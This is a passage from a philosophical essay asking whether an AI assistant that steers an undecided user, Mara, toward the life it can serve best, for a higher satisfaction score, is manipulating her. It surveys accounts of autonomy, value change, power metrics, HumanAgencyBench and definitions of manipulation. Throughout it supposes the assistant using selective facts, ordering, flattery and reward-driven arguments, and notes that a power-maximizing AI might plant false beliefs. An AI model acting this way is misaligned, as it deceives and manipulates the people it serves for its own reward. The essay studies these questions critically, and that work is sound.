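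Because τ includes the AI's actions, Mara could also object to how she came to her preference. But she would have to know about the steering, and the rule doesn't require anyone to tell her. As alternatives, Kanwal and Tran mention requiring approval over a period of time or adding up later regrets with a discount. If the assistant steers her in the first month and someone checks her approval at the end of every month for ten years, all 120 checks come after the steering.

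They combine this rule with an influence budget and a rule against worsening factual errors. But the rule about factual errors expressly excludes moral disagreement, so it would not prohibit the altruist's novel.

Asking for approval beforehand gives very different results, as some cases from earlier discussions show.

| Case | Beforehand | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, steered into the private life | No view | Approves |
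| Her twin, talked into it | Objects | Approves |
| The altruist, given the novel | Objects | Approves |
| Diana, nudged to exercise when tired | Objects | Approves |
| Derek, pushed into being a poet | Approves | Objects |
| Pettigrew's unhappy parent, nudged to adopt | Approves | Approves |

Requiring prior approval protects the twin and the altruist, but it also stops Diana's trainer and lets Derek's assistant make him miserable. Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have any veto over the future. An American abolitionist of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been glad that slavery was gone, but would probably have recoiled from interracial marriage. Requiring such people's approval in advance would have protected some of their worst opinions.

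Requiring approval at both times stops more bad influence, but also more good influence. It still allows the nudge that left Pettigrew's parent much worse off by her own scores. It must also give the same result for Diana and the altruist, because their answers are the same.

Meta-preferences might distinguish those two. Diana may want to become someone who exercises, while the altruist presumably doesn't want to become an egoist. This is an improvement, but higher-order wishes are not always the better ones. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Fred's higher-order wish seems plainly right. But a man brought up to think compassion is a weakness might wish just as sincerely to be rid of it, and few people would want an AI to help him.

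Mara has no meta-preference that settles her question, and she has no view of the outcome beforehand. She could still approve a process without knowing where it will lead. For example, she might agree to hear the two arguments in both orders and spend a month trying each life, then say afterwards whether she thought the process was fair. If the assistant planned to begin with the private life because it could serve that one better, it would have to tell her so when asking for her agreement, and she would probably refuse. Approval of the process seems the most useful kind of approval for an open question, although her agreement may itself depend on how the assistant describes the process.

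### What reflection can still do

Reflection remains a good way to find mistakes. Any sensible version of it gives Fred the box with the diamond. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes someone who wants revenge on a rival family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes his mind. It also describes a campaigner against green shoes who thinks she is acting out of goodness, but would reconsider if she saw how much of her motive was bitterness. Carlsmith adds a traveller whose preferences among three cities run in a circle, so she keeps paying to swap one holiday for another. She would sort out her preferences once she noticed she was losing money. These people all have something settled, such as a wish to act well or to keep their money, that lets them recognise the mistake.

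Different kinds of reflection may also lead to many of the same conclusions, even if not all. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. An assistant could use these shared conclusions to keep Mara away from lives that hardly any version of her would want, without pretending to know which of the two good lives she should have.

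Yudkowsky suggests that, between friends, one should not extrapolate beyond the point where the other would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thought that powerful AIs would call for different precautions. The rule would suit an assistant that corrects mistakes, because Fred will agree about the box as soon as he looks inside. It helps Mara much less, because she might readily agree to either life if the assistant argued for it first.

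Carlsmith's answer is to treat idealised selves as advisers and stop looking for one authoritative procedure. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere and has unlimited time and patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. If it built a civilisation of ghosts and became harder and harder to understand, he would trust it less, and only his own choice would determine when he stopped deferring to it. He thinks that such choices partly create a person's values, but admits that he has not worked out how they differ from arbitrary picking.

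Mara could choose her advisers in the same way. She might trust what she thinks after a long walk or a talk with someone on the school board, and distrust anything she decides late at night in the middle of a game. Her way of reflecting would then have authority because she gave it some, which partly answers the complaint that no procedure has any. But this works only if the choice is her own. If the assistant recommends a way of reflecting because it knows which life Mara will end up preferring, it is still steering her.

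## Autonomy as a limit on influence

Mara's way of reflecting has authority only if she chose it herself, and perhaps the same is true of her values. On this view, an AI may influence what people want as long as the values they end up with are their own. Philosophers discuss this condition as autonomy, or self-government. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman points out that political freedom matters largely because people use it to act on values that are in some sense theirs. He adds that every value has a history of outside influences, so a theory of autonomy has to explain which of them leave a person governing herself.

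### What makes a value someone's own

Harry Frankfurt argues that a person makes a desire her own by wanting it to be the one she acts on. He compares three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving and fights it, and when he loses he can fairly say that a force other than his own moved him. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The third is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the third addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have stopped. On this view, whether a desire is a person's own depends only on how her desires fit together now, so it doesn't matter where they came from.

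The philosopher Alfred Mele has devised cases to show that how a person acquired her values does matter to whether she acts freely. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells one about Beth, who was petty and somewhat cruel at school and spent years making herself kind, and Chuck, who enjoyed torturing animals and trained himself not to feel guilty about it. One night a team of psychologists erases Beth's values and implants Chuck's, but leaves her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, so she thinks it over, concludes that morality is a system for weaklings, endorses the desire without reservation, and kills him. Beth meets Frankfurt's conditions as well as anyone could, yet many people find it hard to believe that she acted freely.

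Christman's test for whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire looks at how the desire arose. Mele (1993) quotes its three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

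Beth was asleep, so the test depends on what she would have done if she had known what the psychologists were doing. The kind woman who went to bed would have resisted them, so by this test the desire to kill George is not her own. But the test gives this result only if we apply it to Beth as she was before the change, because the Beth who woke up might thank the psychologists.

Relational accounts of autonomy grew out of a dispute described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics held that the ideal of autonomy overlooks how much people depend on one another, and most defenders replied that it need not. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds of relational account. On a causally relational account, relationships help a person develop and use the ability to govern herself, so a girl whose parents decide everything for her may never acquire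 that ability. On a constitutively relational account, autonomy consists partly in a person's social position, so living under someone else's control can make her less autonomous however capable she becomes. Gerald Dworkin, by contrast, thought an autonomous person could define himself as a slave.

Relational accounts have some trouble with Beth's case. If the psychologists leave town and she goes back to her friends and her job, her present relationships may be healthy. A relational account could condemn what happened only by also counting the power the psychologists had over her that night, which would make the account partly historical.

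### The same accounts applied to Mara

Suppose the assistant steers Mara into the private life by describing it first and more vividly. She now wants her evenings of games and is glad to want them, so on Frankfurt's account the desire is hers. She cared a great deal about how she would live, so she was never a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. But she had not sided with either life until the assistant steered her toward one.

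Christman's test is harder to apply to Mara. Beth would have resisted because the psychologists were destroying values she already had. Mara has no existing value on this question, so if she resisted, she would have to be objecting to the method. Suppose the assistant had told her, "I am starting with the games because people often choose what they hear about first, and games are what I do best." She might well have objected. If it had said, "I am starting with the life I know most about," she might not have minded. Both statements could be true, and there may be nothing about her that determines which one she should have in mind. Whether she would have resisted may then be as indeterminate as her original choice.

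The test may also be too strict. Someone may love being able to play the piano and hate how her teacher made her practise, but it would be odd to conclude that her love of playing is not her own.

The test is more useful when the person attends to the process, as Mara would if the assistant had to ask her to approve it beforehand. The third condition might help later on, because Mele reports that Christman wanted it to cover a person's present rationality too. The test could then also detect a routine of games that gradually left Mara unable to think clearly about her life.

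On a relational account, Mara's autonomy depends mainly on whether she has other people to talk to, whether she could easily change assistants, and what power the company has over her. On a constitutively relational account, the arrangement could be objectionable even if the assistant's advice were scrupulous, much as it would be on a republican view of freedom. Such an account is less useful for judging whether this particular preference is her own.

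| Account of what makes a value one's own | Beth's wish to kill George | Mara's preference for the private life |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she wants the desire to move her | Her own | Her own |
| Christman: she would not have resisted its development | Not her own | Depends on how one describes the process to her |
| Relational: her relationships support or permit self-government | Depends on whether past power over her counts | Depends on the company's power and on whom else she can turn to |

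### Where the first autonomous self comes from

If a value is a person's own only when an autonomous self has accepted it, we need to know what made that self autonomous. It judged the value by standards it already had. Those standards must also have been its own, so an earlier self must have accepted them, and so on back to infancy, when the person had not yet accepted any standards.

Frankfurt faces a similar regress that runs upwards. If a desire is mine because I want it to move me, I may need a further desire to make that want mine, and so on. He answers that a person can end the series by committing herself to a desire. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on her work can refuse to discuss whether she has a further desire endorsing that one. But the psychologists made Beth wholehearted too.

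Cyr uses the regress to defend Frankfurt. A person's first free action must come from a character she did not control. If such an action can still be free, then not controlling one's character does not rule out freedom, and Beth may have acted freely. Frankfurt later accepted this conclusion. He wrote that a manipulator can give someone a new character and leave her responsible for acting on it, and that it makes no difference whether natural forces or other people's designs shaped her. Cyr allows that freedom comes in degrees. Beth has less of it than an adult who has had years to shape her own character, but she can gain more by examining what she has become.

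Beth differs from a child, though, because a child's first character does not replace an earlier one. We can therefore accept that people start with values they did not choose and still object when someone erases the values they have since made their own. This objection protects Beth and Mara's twin, who has a settled preference for public work. It doesn't protect Mara, because on this one question she, like the child, has no settled preference to erase.

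Christman's test avoids the backward regress because it does not require the earlier self to have chosen the value. It requires only that she was thinking well enough, without interference, and did not resist the value. A person can meet those conditions before she has any autonomous values. But this weaker requirement also makes the test easier for an assistant to satisfy when the earlier self has no opinion.

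In any case, Cyr's argument is about whether manipulated people are free. It does not excuse those who manipulate them, just as the wife's love did not excuse the bribed matchmaker.

### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that an AI should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. Its premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are problematic and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how they change. Legitimacy depends on how the change came about, much as a government's legitimacy depends on how it gained and uses power. Ammann avoids judging the new values themselves because it is unclear whether the earlier or the later self should judge them.

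Ammann compares people who come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Almost everyone will see something wrong in Elsa's case and not in Daniel's, although the result is the same. She suggests the difference lies in self-determination. Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course at any point, while the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to do so.

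Finley, Ammann's third character, had no particular attitude to jazz until a recommendation system showed Finley many videos about it. Within weeks, Finley was obsessed. Ammann considers this case mixed. Finley did not set out to explore jazz, commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. But nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa.

Mara is a little better placed than Finley, because she asked for help and already sees something good in both lives. Still, the ability to change course may not protect her much. She can stop playing any evening, but if the steering has worked, she won't want to, and the ability will go unused. It would protect her better if she used it early, for example by asking for the same advice again with the two lives in the other order.

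Ammann offers her criterion as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education. One reader objected that some good changes cannot allow second thoughts, just as it may be dangerous to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann saw the appeal of this objection but thought that giving up on legitimacy risked much worse outcomes. She would refuse even to press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process let people back out.

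The other harm, blocking legitimate change, is easier to overlook. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which people adopt a simple measure of something they care about and then stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who focus on their grade averages may lose sight of curiosity and wisdom. They also become less likely to discover the mistake, because they are now paying attention to the measure. An AI that pursues the measure more effectively than people do makes this worse. A company's AI hiring system, for instance, will reliably find candidates who fit the existing criteria, but recruiters will never meet the unusual applicant who might have changed their minds about what to look for.

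Something similar could happen to Mara without any steering. If the assistant asks her to rate each evening's entertainment out of ten, she will have a daily record of her enjoyment but no record of her usefulness.

A critic of the sequence replied that people's final values should not change at all, and that apparent changes are only changes in how people pursue them. Even if that is right for settled values, Mara has not yet settled how to weigh usefulness against enjoyment. Settling this would be a legitimate change, and an AI could block it.

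### Preserving options and power

Several researchers have tried to turn concern for autonomy into something an AI could calculate. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI that aims only to do what people intend will tend to change their intentions to simpler ones, which are easier to fulfil. They propose that AI systems protect human agency as a separate aim. They also warn that feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control, so Mara's sense that the decision was hers would not reassure them. In their simulations, even truthful and non-coercive AI advisers could drastically change people's goals when the advisers' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

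They define agency by the goals open to a person. Each goal gets a value f, which combines how much it contributes to her well-being with her capacity to achieve it. The AI scores an action by

K′ = Σ U_i × f(g_i after the action)

where U_i is 1 if the value of goal g_i has not fallen, and some penalty factor ζ_i if it has. Without the factor, a large gain in one goal could justify the complete loss of another, which is what Mitelut and colleagues want to prevent.

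The formula can still favor an action that eliminates one of a person's goals. Suppose public work scores 6 for Mara and private life scores 9, for a total of 15. An action that raises private life to 16 but makes public work impossible scores 16 + ζ × 0 = 16, whatever the value of ζ. The penalty multiplies what remains of the damaged goal, so it is zero when the goal is lost entirely. A designer could fix this by subtracting a penalty for the amount lost.

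Making the score respond correctly to steering is harder. If f reflects how much Mara values each goal, steering her away from public work lowers f for that goal, and the AI will count a loss of agency. But it will count the same loss if she changes her mind after an honest talk with a neighbour. If f instead reflects facts about her well-being that don't depend on her preferences, steering may leave both goals as valuable and achievable as before, in which case the score will not change.

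Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, deliberately keep a person's actual goals out of the calculation. Their AI increases people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have, and forms no beliefs about which goals those are. It measures a person's power in bits:

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that Mara would achieve goal g if she had it, given her knowledge and limited rationality. Setting ζ above 1 gives extra weight to goals she can achieve reliably. If she could be sure of either life, her power with respect to them would be log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If public work became impossible, her power would fall to log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits.

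Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without guessing where she wanted to go. The full objective also adds up power across people in a way that protects each person's last remaining choice. If Mara has only one bit of power, the AI cannot justify taking it away by giving more power to another person who already has a choice.

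This would remove the assistant's incentive to steer Mara towards the life it can serve best, because its score would not depend on what she wants.

For the same reason, the score does not change when someone changes what she wants. Before the steering, Mara could have had either life by choosing it, and afterwards she still could. Her power is one bit both times, and the same would be true of her twin if the assistant talked the twin out of a firm preference for public work. The main weakness of any measure that counts options or power seems to be that it records what people could achieve but not how they came to have their goals. An AI with such an objective has no reason to rewrite people's goals for its own convenience, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so as a side effect or as a means to something else. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might sometimes give people false beliefs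 about how others will behave, if those beliefs made them better at achieving their goals. They suggest adding a penalty for that.

A defender of the measure could try to include goals about oneself, such as becoming a person who wants to do public work. The measure would then record a loss if the games were so addictive that Mara could no longer develop any other interest. But it still wouldn't record milder steering. Mara might well come to love the flood committee if she joined it for a month, so becoming a person who wants to do public work remains within her power, even though she no longer has a reason to try.

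### Advisers that reason with the user

An AI could protect Mara's part in the decision more directly by reasoning with her instead of for her. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang, 2025) describes a personalised adviser that keeps one model of who its user is and another of who she wishes to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together.

An adviser faces a difficulty when someone rejects part of its model of their values. A lapsed vegetarian might tell the adviser that he no longer thinks eating meat is wrong. The adviser may have misunderstood him from the beginning, his values may have changed, or he may be making excuses. An adviser that always holds him to his earlier values will obstruct real changes, while one that always accepts his latest statement will indulge his excuses.

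Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", a continuing discussion in which both sides have to explain themselves. The adviser can ask what the user felt when he gave up and whether he has met demands like this before. The adviser readily updates its model for a small change that is easy to understand, but requires better reasons for an abrupt and unexplained one. Even when it declines to update, it cannot overrule him.

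Such an adviser would find no gap to close in Mara's case, because she wishes to be both useful and happy, with no set balance between the two. Lang accepts that people's ideals may be underdetermined in this way. He also follows the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that in some hard choices neither option is better, and the chooser has to make one worth choosing by committing to it. The adviser could tell Mara that she seems to face such a choice, remind her of what she has cared about, describe what each life would involve, and leave the commitment to her. Of the proposals here, this one seems to suit an open question best.

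An AI adviser still has plenty of opportunities to steer the person it advises. Lang worries that people who trust a machine's judgment may accept a false description of themselves, which then comes true because they believe it. He replies that friends, advertisers and politicians already influence us, that the adviser can keep to plain facts by default, and that many personalised advisers are safer than one central authority. The last point is weaker if a million of those advisers run on one company's model and share the same slight bias.

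The rule about abrupt changes also creates a problem for someone like Mara. Once the adviser has recorded the private life as her ideal, she will have to justify going back to public work, although she never had to justify leaving it. It would be fairer to record that the question was open and how she settled it.

### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how far chatbots support people's ability to shape their own futures. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, automated checks kept the best 2,000, and the researchers selected 500 of those that differed from one another. They sent the selected messages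 to 25 chatbots, and OpenAI's o3 model graded each reply out of 10, deducting points for each fault on a list.

As a check on the grading, 468 people assessed 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The automated grades were therefore at least more consistent with human opinion than a single person's, though the disagreement among people also shows how contested the idea of agency is.

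The value-manipulation test gives the imaginary user a very unusual value, such as a passion for palindromes or for a certain colour, and a decision in which that value conflicts with something conventional like money. A chatbot does well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it pushes the user towards the money. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values because political or religious ones might have triggered the chatbots' safety rules. In the test on important decisions, the user asks the chatbot to make a major life choice for them and promises to act on the answer.

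| Average score (%) | Avoiding value manipulation | Leaving important decisions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 56.2 | 30.3 |
| xAI | 52.0 | 17.8 |
| Anthropic | 25.1 | 59.5 |
| All 25 models | 42.1 | 39.2 |

Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but the least on value manipulation. One likely reason is that doing what users say helps a chatbot on that test but hurts it on another. Such a chatbot will respect a user's love of palindromes, but it will also make the user's decisions when asked. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore advise against using the results to rank models. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025, and developers have released several since. Scores also varied a great deal between models from the same company, so they may be a poor guide to today's models.

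The bigger limitation for Mara is that the value test's imaginary users all have a firm value that the chatbot might override, as her twin does. The test on important decisions is closer to her situation, but a chatbot could score well on it by describing one life more attractively than the other and then telling her to decide for herself. Each test is also a single exchange, but steering a user may take months.

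Researchers could test whether a chatbot steers users by presenting it with the same undecided user many times and varying only which of the user's possible lives it was equipped to help with. If its descriptions and advice favoured whichever life it could help with, something other than the user's reasons would be influencing its answers. Researchers could detect this without knowing what the user really valued.

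## Non-manipulation and its definitions

Many people would call an assistant manipulative if its advice to undecided users always favoured the life it was equipped to help with. A rule against manipulation also seems to suit Mara's case, because it concerns how an influence works and so might protect her even if nobody knows which life she should have.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. They usually contrast it with coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option, and with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons they can assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that one person might use to change another's mind, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips and nagging. People call all of these manipulation, but they work very differently. Nagging is hard to miss, whereas exaggeration works best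 if the listener takes the speaker for an impartial adviser.

A definition that depends on what Mara ought to want is not useful in her case, because it gives no answer to the question her values leave open.

### Accounts of manipulation

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as films portray them. It doesn't cover any of Irving's tactics, because Tonya keeps deliberating. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, but that includes graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a suit to an interview. One could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but then we need a way to tell which ones, which the definition was supposed to provide.

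Other philosophers say that manipulation makes a person reason worse. On Massimo Renzo's version, a manipulator gets someone to respond badly to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Mara has good reason to live either life, so we can't use the first possibility to decide whether she is being manipulated. The second can still apply, because she might choose a good life for a bad reason.

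Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and attention should go to what is relevant to the choice. If the assistant gives Mara a false belief about the flood committee, we can see the fault without knowing which life is right for her. The standard for desires doesn't help, because she has reason to want both lives. The standard for attention helps only partly. If the assistant keeps her mind on the games, whether that is too much attention depends on how much enjoyment matters compared with usefulness, which she has never settled.

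In 2025 Noggle extended his account to nagging and emotional blackmail, which can leave a person's beliefs accurate. He argues that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment, which is also a mistake. But Mara has no judgment about which life is better, so pressure to choose one could not make her act against her better judgment.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Mara's tendency to prefer whichever life she hears about first could be such a weakness. To call it one, we only have to agree that the order of the descriptions is no reason to choose either life.

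The usual objection is that guilt trips and nagging are open. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use such tactics openly have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. That seems unlikely of a teenager who nags for a new phone. One could instead require only that the manipulator hide his aim, but the teenager is open about that too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies this second definition to AI, describing manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. It measures the effect by how far users' beliefs shift during a conversation. That measure could miss the steering of Mara, who might change what she wants without changing any belief about either life.

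In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims at a goal by a method whose choice is not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the person. He used to call this carelessness, but dropped the word because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care. On his view, manipulators don't care whether their method shows the person why she should do what they want.

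His definition doesn't require a human intention. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, even if no single designer meant to trap anyone. Similarly, YouTube's algorithm for choosing the next video has the function of keeping people watching, and it doesn't choose videos to reveal reasons. This makes the definition easier to apply to an assistant that accidentally learned to steer users.

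Fourati and colleagues define manipulation for goals that people form while working with an AI. They accept that the AI will influence those goals, but they count the influence as manipulation if it steers a person while weakening her ability to recognise, inspect, contest or redirect it. The definition therefore applies to Mara even though she had no earlier goal for the assistant to override.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

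*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features someone could use to define manipulation by AI, and the problems with each, but does not settle on one definition.

An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the AI's actions to its reward that runs through the person. Mara's assistant has such a path, because describing the games first affects her preference, which affects the satisfaction score. But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A poorly trained system may never act on its incentive, and a system that acted at random could, by a remote chance, do exactly what a manipulator would do.

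Intent distinguishes such a fluke from a pattern. Under the paper's definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Ashton, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed four conditions for an AI to intend a result: it had alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresaw that its action would cause the result, and the result benefits it. Mara's assistant could have described public work first, it can see which life she picks, and it scores 9 instead of 6 if she picks the private one. Foresight is the hardest condition to check, because researchers would have to find out what the assistant predicted.

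A test based on work by Kenton and colleagues might help. They describe an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Researchers could simulate a version of Mara who leaned towards the life she heard about *last*, and give the assistant time to learn this. If the assistant then moved the games to the end, it would be hard to call the original order an accident.

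Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They say that influence she is aware of is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. But people can resent nagging and still have their other options, so it doesn't seem to be coercion. It is also unclear what she must be unaware of for the influence to be covert. Mara knows that she is talking to an AI, but she may not know how its developers trained it or why it began with the games. Carroll and colleagues find no answer that would suit every context.

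The last feature is harm. On one definition the paper considers, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. If the assistant steers Mara into the private life when she would otherwise have done public work, she is worse off on one completion of her values and better off on another, so this definition does not determine whether the assistant harmed her.

Some researchers avoid having to judge whether influence is harmful by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn. Such a program is meant to change what pupils believe, and pupils can agree to that.

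| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Does it need a fact about what Mara ought to want? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It works without her deliberation | No |
| Renzo | It makes her respond badly to her reasons | For what she chooses, yes; for why she chooses it, no |
| Noggle (1996) | It gives her a faulty belief, desire, emotion or focus of attention | For desires, and often for attention |
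| Susser and colleagues | It is hidden and exploits a weakness | No |
| Klenk | The method was not chosen to reveal reasons | No |
| Fourati and colleagues | It weakens her ability to notice, question or redirect it | No |
| Carroll and colleagues: incentive, intent, covertness | The AI gains from it, plans it and does not reveal it | No |
| Carroll and colleagues: harm | It leaves her worse off | Yes |

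A rule against manipulation can therefore apply to open questions, provided that influence can count as manipulation without harm or a faulty desire. Whether the assistant manipulated Mara then depends on what she noticed and how it chose its words. These facts may be hard to discover, but they exist even when there is no fact about which life is better for her.

### Three ways to talk Mara into the private life

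Suppose the assistant wants Mara to choose the private life because it can serve that life better. It could try to influence her choice in at least three ways.

The AI could try to persuade her by argument. It tells her that it will make the case for the private life, which is also the life it can help with most. It points out that she has spent four decades doing what other people needed, and it answers her objections fairly and accurately. But it argues only because it predicts that argument will work on her, and it would have complimented her instead if it had expected that to work better.

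The AI could influence Mara by selecting which facts to mention. It offers to go over both lives with her, and everything it says is true. It mentions that the flood committee meets late on winter evenings and that there is a series of novels she has always meant to read, but it leaves out the neighbour whose house flooded last year. Mara already knows about the neighbour, so she ends up with no false belief. The selection works by affecting what she has in mind when she decides.

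The AI could flatter her by saying that a woman with her imagination would be wasted on a committee, though it has no grounds for thinking so. She would enjoy hearing this and not notice how much it affected her.

| Is it manipulation? | Argument | Selection | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Noggle (1996) | No | No clear answer | Yes |
| Susser and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
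| Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fourati and colleagues | No | Yes | Probably |
| Incentive, intent and covertness together | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same three features plus harm | No | No clear answer | No clear answer |

The accounts differ most on whether rational argument can be manipulative. Klenk discusses a similar case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win. Klenk thinks she is still acting manipulatively. This may seem odd, because the voters hear the same arguments an honest politician might have given. Mara also gets accurate reasons and can reject them.

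Still, Klenk's verdict helps her judge the assistant, because one that argues only when argument works will switch to flattery when she is tired and flattery works better. She could accept today's argument on its merits and still have good reason not to rely on the assistant tomorrow. It therefore seems better to treat indifference to reasons as a fault in the assistant that does not necessarily wrong her in every conversation.

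The selection case exposes a gap in Klenk's definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, whether influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer cares about revealing reasons for what he *wants* the person to do. An assistant that sincerely tried to show Mara every good reason for the private life, and none for public work, would not count as manipulative. One could close the gap by requiring the assistant to care equally about revealing the reasons on the other side. A lawyer who argues for one client would fail that stricter requirement, but everyone knows the lawyer is on the client's side, while Mara thinks she has asked for advice.

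Flattery that the target recognises is a hard case for the hidden-influence account. A customer can recognise a compliment as a sales technique and still buy the car because of it. On Susser and colleagues' account, this is only attempted manipulation. Noggle's account might still count this as manipulation, since the customer would be acting on pride that doesn't suit the situation.

A defender of the assistant might say that it has to describe one life first and can't mention everything, so it may as well choose the order and the facts that lead to the best result. Supporters of nudges make the same argument about cafeterias, where some food has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and is bound to bump into other passengers. That does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate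 out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the order of the two descriptions will inevitably influence Mara, but this doesn't entitle the assistant to use the order for its own purposes.

Even if the assistant manipulated Mara, we still need to explain why that was wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, for example, has probably acted rightly. Harm can't be the whole explanation, since people also object to manipulation that benefits them. Noggle now suggests that manipulation is bad only because mistakes are bad. On that view, Mara can complain about the misplaced pride but not about the preference it left her with, because that preference is not a mistake.

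Renzo's explanation suits Mara's case better. He thinks a manipulator uses another person's ability to act on reasons as a tool for the manipulator's own ends, and that this is wrong even when it is done for that person's benefit. The assistant made Mara's deliberation serve its purpose, and she can object to this without claiming that she ended up with the wrong life. Sarah Buss is more tolerant of manipulation. She points out that it normally leaves people to make their own choices, and that courtship would be hard to imagine without some of it. But in courtship both people usually know to expect some manipulation.

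### Informing without aiming at the result

A stricter rule would let an AI give people information but forbid it from trying to steer what they end up wanting. The assistant could tell Mara something that changes her mind, but it could not choose what to tell her in order to change her mind in a particular direction. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* discusses this proposal sympathetically. The proposal fits the ordinary idea that a manipulated person's action really comes from someone else's will.

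The rule would forbid all three ways of talking Mara into the private life, including the honest argument. It is also easy to state as a condition on the assistant's reward, which must be the same whichever life she chooses, so that the reward does not favor either.

Byrnes still rejects the rule because he thinks an AI that explains things well, like a good tutor, has to care what its listener comes to believe, and so partly what she comes to want. This matters to him because he most wants advanced AI to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people.

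This objection is strong against an AI that has no aims for its listener's mind, but weaker against one that wants her to understand and is indifferent to what she chooses. A good geography teacher wants her pupils to know what life in a desert is like, but may not care whether any of them moves to one. The two aims are especially easy to separate in Mara's case because, by stipulation, she already knows the relevant facts, so the assistant can stop explaining well before it reaches her choice.

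Two problems remain. The first is that several explanations may be equally clear and lead to different choices. Suppose two accounts of her options would each enable Mara to answer nine questions out of ten about both lives. After one of them she has a 70% chance of choosing the private life, and after the other a 30% chance. An assistant with a reward only for her understanding is indifferent between the accounts. Add the slightest bonus for subscriptions, and it will always pick the first. If it chooses at random, her overall chance is

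0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

which removes the bias, although the toss still affects what she chooses. So the rule has to cover how the assistant breaks ties as well as what it is mainly trying to do.

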